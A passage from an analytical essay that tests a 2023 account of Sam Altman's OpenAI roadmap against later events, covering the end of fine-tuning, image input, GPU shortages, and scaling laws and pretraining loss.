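OpenAI explained the decision in an email to customers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that writing a better prompt is now cheaper and faster, so it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Only the year before, OpenAI had compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit in a guide for businesses.

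Developers raised several objections:

- One asked whether the money spent on training a GPT-4.1 mini model would be wasted once OpenAI retired that model. As the schedule turned out, the answer is largely yes.
- In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters wrote that prompts and retrieval (looking up relevant text and adding it to the prompt) could not keep a personality consistent.
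- A customer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money, and felt that the closure hurt the main appeal of its services.
- Another developer suspected a lack of GPUs, and expected fine-tuning to stay away until OpenAI's new data centres had "some gpu power to spare".

OpenAI's explanation is plausible and consistent with its 2023 finding that the better model gained less from fine-tuning. Prompt caching also weakened one of the main economic arguments for the service. Customers used to fine-tune partly to avoid sending long instructions with every request, but on GPT-6 Astra 5,000 tokens of cached instructions cost no more than 500 ordinary ones. Rinat Abdullin, founder of the AI consultancy BitGN, similarly wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. The GPU explanation is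 still possible, though forum users offer only suspicion to support it. Some customers still need fine-tuning, such as the developer with the fictional characters.

Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, thinks the market has split. A few companies with their own machine-learning teams and GPUs train models more than ever, and everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Sawers reaches a similar conclusion, though he was writing for Tessl, which sells products for the second kind of work. Customers who still want to fine-tune can use LoRA on openly available models, or managed services for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own platform, plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than OpenAI.

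### Image input

Habib reported that multimodality would come in 2024, and it was the only item on the list that OpenAI delivered early. Paying ChatGPT users could ask questions about images in autumn 2023, and developers got a preview in the API on 6 November. An image of 1,080 by 1,080 pixels cost $0.00765, the same price as 765 tokens of text input. One early user was Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people with tasks such as identifying a product.

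Habib had written that image input could not go "to everyone" until OpenAI had more GPUs, so its general release may be the fairer date to compare with the roadmap. That release came on time, on 9 April 2024, with the stable version of GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o followed on 13 May and accepted images from the start.

Image input has since become a standard feature. OpenAI lists text and images as inputs for GPT-6 Astra, which outputs only text. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as it had announced two weeks earlier (OpenAI, 2026), and will shut down the model's last API versions on 14 January 2027.

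## The GPU shortage and the scaling-law remarks

By Habib's account, the GPU shortage affected five things, including image input. He opened *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* with the shortage, before the roadmap. The developers' biggest complaint was that the API was slow and unreliable, and Altman attributed most of this to a lack of GPUs. The shortage also kept OpenAI from giving more customers the 32,000-token version of GPT-4 and from expanding fine-tuning. It also limited dedicated capacity, a service that gave customers a private copy of a model if they committed $100,000 up front.

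Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Kahn that GPUs were evidently "the primary constraint" even for a company with access to Microsoft's infrastructure. But she was commenting on Habib's notes, so her remark does not corroborate them. OpenAI's statements over the next three years are better evidence.

### When OpenAI ran short

On 14 November 2023, eight days after its developer conference, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023) quoted Altman as saying that the surge in usage had "exceeded our capacity". He did not mention chips that day, but when OpenAI reopened sign-ups a month later, he thanked customers for their patience while it found more GPUs. A chip shortage may not explain all of that month's trouble, as Quartz reported that ChatGPT was also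 attracting more cyberattacks and had suffered outages and abnormally high traffic within days of the conference.

Altman was blunter about the shortage when OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, writing that the company was "out of GPUs". Subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan got the model immediately, but Plus subscribers had to wait for OpenAI to add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week. A month later, ChatGPT's new image generator became so popular that Altman said "our GPUs are melting" and announced temporary limits on its use.

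OpenAI attributed at least one disruption to something other than GPUs. Between 30 March and 1 April, many people could not create accounts or log in. *Issues with new sign ups* traced this to a surge in demand that overloaded OpenAI's account services. It mentioned a newly launched feature without naming it, though the dates fit the image generator.

In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published the company's yearly computing capacity in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). She gave it in gigawatts, which measure electrical power rather than the number of chips. The last column of the table shows her revenue figures divided by her capacity figures.

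| Year | Computing capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Capacity and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Friar concluded that more computing power would have brought in customers and money faster. The figures would look much the same if OpenAI had bought capacity to match its sales, and Friar had an interest in justifying large spending on data centres. But OpenAI turned away paying customers again in 2026, which suggests that the shortage was real.

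On 10 September 2026, a week after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 plan. Existing subscribers kept their access. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, who called demand "unprecedented" and said the company was adding capacity. Later that month, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, interpreted changes to OpenAI's prices as another sign of the shortage, though OpenAI had not announced this.

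OpenAI has ordered far more computing capacity than it had in 2025. Osmonbekov lists plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom, together nearly fourteen times the 2025 capacity. In 2023 OpenAI relied on a single provider of computing power. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) names ten companies that now supply its chips, data centres or energy, and reports the first test results for Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed for running models.

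Chip makers may even be planning for too many sales. According to *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless* (Duprey, 2026), Altman pointed out at an event on 16 November that many suppliers were planning around the same few buyers. He still considered the real demand solid, according to a report from the same event, *샘 올트먼 "젠슨 황은 내 영웅…영웅도 결점은 있어"* (박, 2026).

### More chips or more efficient models

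The shortage was therefore real, but its easing is not necessarily why OpenAI shipped the roadmap items. In May 2023 OpenAI lacked the GPUs to offer a 32,000-token context window widely. In November it offered 128,000 tokens to every paying developer, and eight days later it had too little capacity to accept new ChatGPT subscribers. An abundance of chips cannot explain the larger window, so each request must have needed much less GPU time than before.

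OpenAI gave essentially this explanation at the time, attributing GPT-4 Turbo's lower price to work on its performance. On the same day, it doubled the number of tokens per minute that paying GPT-4 customers could use. It did not explain what it had changed. It may have used a smaller model, better software to run it, or both.

More GPUs probably helped too. OpenAI opened GPT-4 to all developers in July 2023, and Altman's thanks in December 2023 show that it was still adding chips. The company's computing capacity tripled between 2023 and 2024, and image input became generally available in 2024. The evidence for efficiency is strongest for price and context length, while the evidence for extra chips is strongest for ChatGPT subscriptions, which were not on the roadmap. For fine-tuning, OpenAI was citing disappointing results instead by November 2023.

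Friar argued in August 2026 that efficiency does not end a shortage if customers respond by using more. Friar cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. This would explain how OpenAI could cut the cost of a given ability so much and still run out of capacity three years later.

### The remark about giant models

In April 2023 Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we're at the end of the era" of "giant, giant models", and that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways. Wired's headline was that the age of giant AI models was already over. Habib's last point was that the press had misunderstood Altman. According to Habib, OpenAI's internal data showed that larger models still performed better, and the company would keep building them, but it could not keep increasing their size as fast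 as it had before.

Altman's original remark was less clear-cut than the headline, since he neither ruled out larger models nor promised them. At the same event, he compared the interest in parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model, and the usual measure of its size) to chip makers' race for higher clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. He said OpenAI cared about capability and would use smaller models if that worked better.

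Habib's version contains a claim about how models improve, a forecast of how fast OpenAI's models would grow, and an inference about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The evidence for each is different.

### Do larger models keep improving?

The claim rests on scaling laws, regularities that link a model's size, training data and computation to its prediction error, or loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability measures the error on that word. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of this measure over all the tokens in a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92.

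Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known scaling laws in 2020, when several of them worked at OpenAI. If neither data nor computation is the limiting factor, they found, the loss *L* depends on the number of parameters *N* as

*L* = (*N*₀/*N*)^0.076,

where *N*₀ is a constant. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.949, a cut of about 5%. Tripling it cuts the loss by about 8%. The improvement is regular but slow, and halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

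Kaplan's group advised developers to use most of any extra computation to make models larger. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that developers should instead increase parameters and training data in equal proportion. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so doubling both takes about four times the computation.

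A small drop in loss can matter a great deal in practice, according to a Weights & Biases summary of a discussion with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team. The team preferred loss to public benchmarks because models often see benchmark questions during training. GPT-4.5 was a direct test of the claim, since OpenAI described it at release as its largest chat model. It predicted text better than GPT-4, according to the loss record OpenAI published in November 2026.

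GPT-4.5 still failed commercially, which suggests that OpenAI may have no reason to sell its largest model even if the scaling law holds. Within seven weeks of launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from the API because GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks at a much lower cost.

### Did the models double or triple each year?

At the rate Habib reported, OpenAI's models would have been 8 to 27 times the size of GPT-4 by May 2026. Checking this forecast requires knowing what he meant by size. He wrote that OpenAI had made its models "millions of times bigger" in a few years, which cannot refer to parameters, because GPT-1, from 2018, had 117 million and the usual outside estimate for GPT-4 is about 15,000 times that. Estimates of training computation do rise about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so Altman may have meant computation.

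OpenAI has not published parameter counts for GPT-4 or its successors. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in July 2023 that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which the model used only a fraction for each token. Starting from that size, the forecast of doubling or tripling each year implies 14 to 49 trillion parameters by May 2026. But in December 2024 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion, with a wide margin of error. If both estimates are roughly right, OpenAI's main model shrank to about a ninth of GPT-4's size in a year when the forecast had it doubling or tripling. Altman's April 2023 remark about using smaller models fits that year better than the correction he gave in London.

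GPT-4.5 came much closer to the forecast. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the year before, wrote at its launch that each 0.5 increase in the version number meant roughly ten times the training computation. If OpenAI followed the Chinchilla proportions, GPT-4.5 would have about 3.2 times as many parameters as GPT-4, just short of the 3.4 to 6.8 times forecast for February 2025. Training computation grew a little over threefold per year between the two models, just above the forecast.

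That growth did not continue steadily. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. By then OpenAI had found another way to improve its models. In September 2024 it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that the model's results improved with more of this training and with more time to think before answering, neither of which requires a larger model.

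This change is visible in tests of what models can do. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that only OpenAI's models improved faster in 2024, and that Anthropic's had no similar acceleration until late 2025.

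Friar's capacity figures give another reason to doubt that model size doubled steadily. OpenAI's capacity tripled each year, but under the Chinchilla proportions, doubling a model's size takes four times the computation and tripling it takes nine. More efficient chips, longer training runs or a larger share of capacity for training could have closed the gap, but most of the new capacity also had to serve a growing number of customers.

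### The loss record of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured before any reinforcement learning. It proposes that AI companies use loss as a common measure for safety standards. OpenAI tested all the models on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric-average probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

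METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the 13 published models. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

The record strongly supports the claim that OpenAI's models would keep improving at prediction, but it is much weaker evidence about their size. If size alone had reduced the loss from 0.91 to 0.76, the later model would be about 11 times as large as GPT-4 by Kaplan's 2020 formula, within Habib's range of 8 to 27. But the match may well be a coincidence, because the same calculation makes GPT-4 only three times as large as GPT-3.5, while outside estimates suggest a factor of about ten if GPT-3.5 was the size of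 GPT-3.

The timing does not fit either. Doubling or tripling in size every year would reduce the loss from GPT-4's level by 0.047 to 0.073 in the first year and slightly less each year after. OpenAI's loss fell less than half that fast until 2026, and then more than twice that fast. The formula comes from experiments on ordinary web text, so the comparison with code is rough, but steady growth in size would not by itself produce such a sharp acceleration.

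Better data and training methods could reduce the loss without a larger model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark result 12-fold, while better model designs and training recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Their models used around a millionth of GPT-4's estimated computation, so the exact factors may not apply to OpenAI.

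In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation that does involve size. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described GPT-5.5 as a new base model that brought together two years of research. gw's explanation seems the most natural reading of the break, though it does not establish how much of the improvement came from larger models. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation instead of dates, which would help to answer that question.

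The flat stretch before 2026 is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 did almost three years earlier, and that GPT-4.5 was the main exception. But OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the change could hide some progress. Mowshowitz also notes that the test used little text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

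### Does continued scaling bring AGI closer?

Habib inferred that AGI was nearer than sceptics thought. His inference depends on what he called the scaling hypothesis, the idea that most of what AGI requires already exists and the remaining work is mainly to use larger models and more data.

The scaling laws do not establish that hypothesis, because they predict loss, not abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki now expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, about where a model gives the correct token a 50% probability, but the scaling laws do not imply this.

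Loss also leaves out a large part of recent progress. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. He still calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that models anyone can download have improved about half as fast at a fixed loss as the best of them have overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether this also applies to companies such as OpenAI.

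Conversely, the loss of OpenAI's models fell sharply in 2026, with no matching break in two indexes of what models can do. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December, though only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

Habib was right that AI had a lot of progress ahead, and in September 2026 Brockman called GPT-6 Astra the start of the "AGI era". But much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, neither of which Habib had mentioned. Both improve with more computation, so they could also be called scaling, but Habib drew his conclusion from a narrower hypothesis about larger models and bigger datasets.
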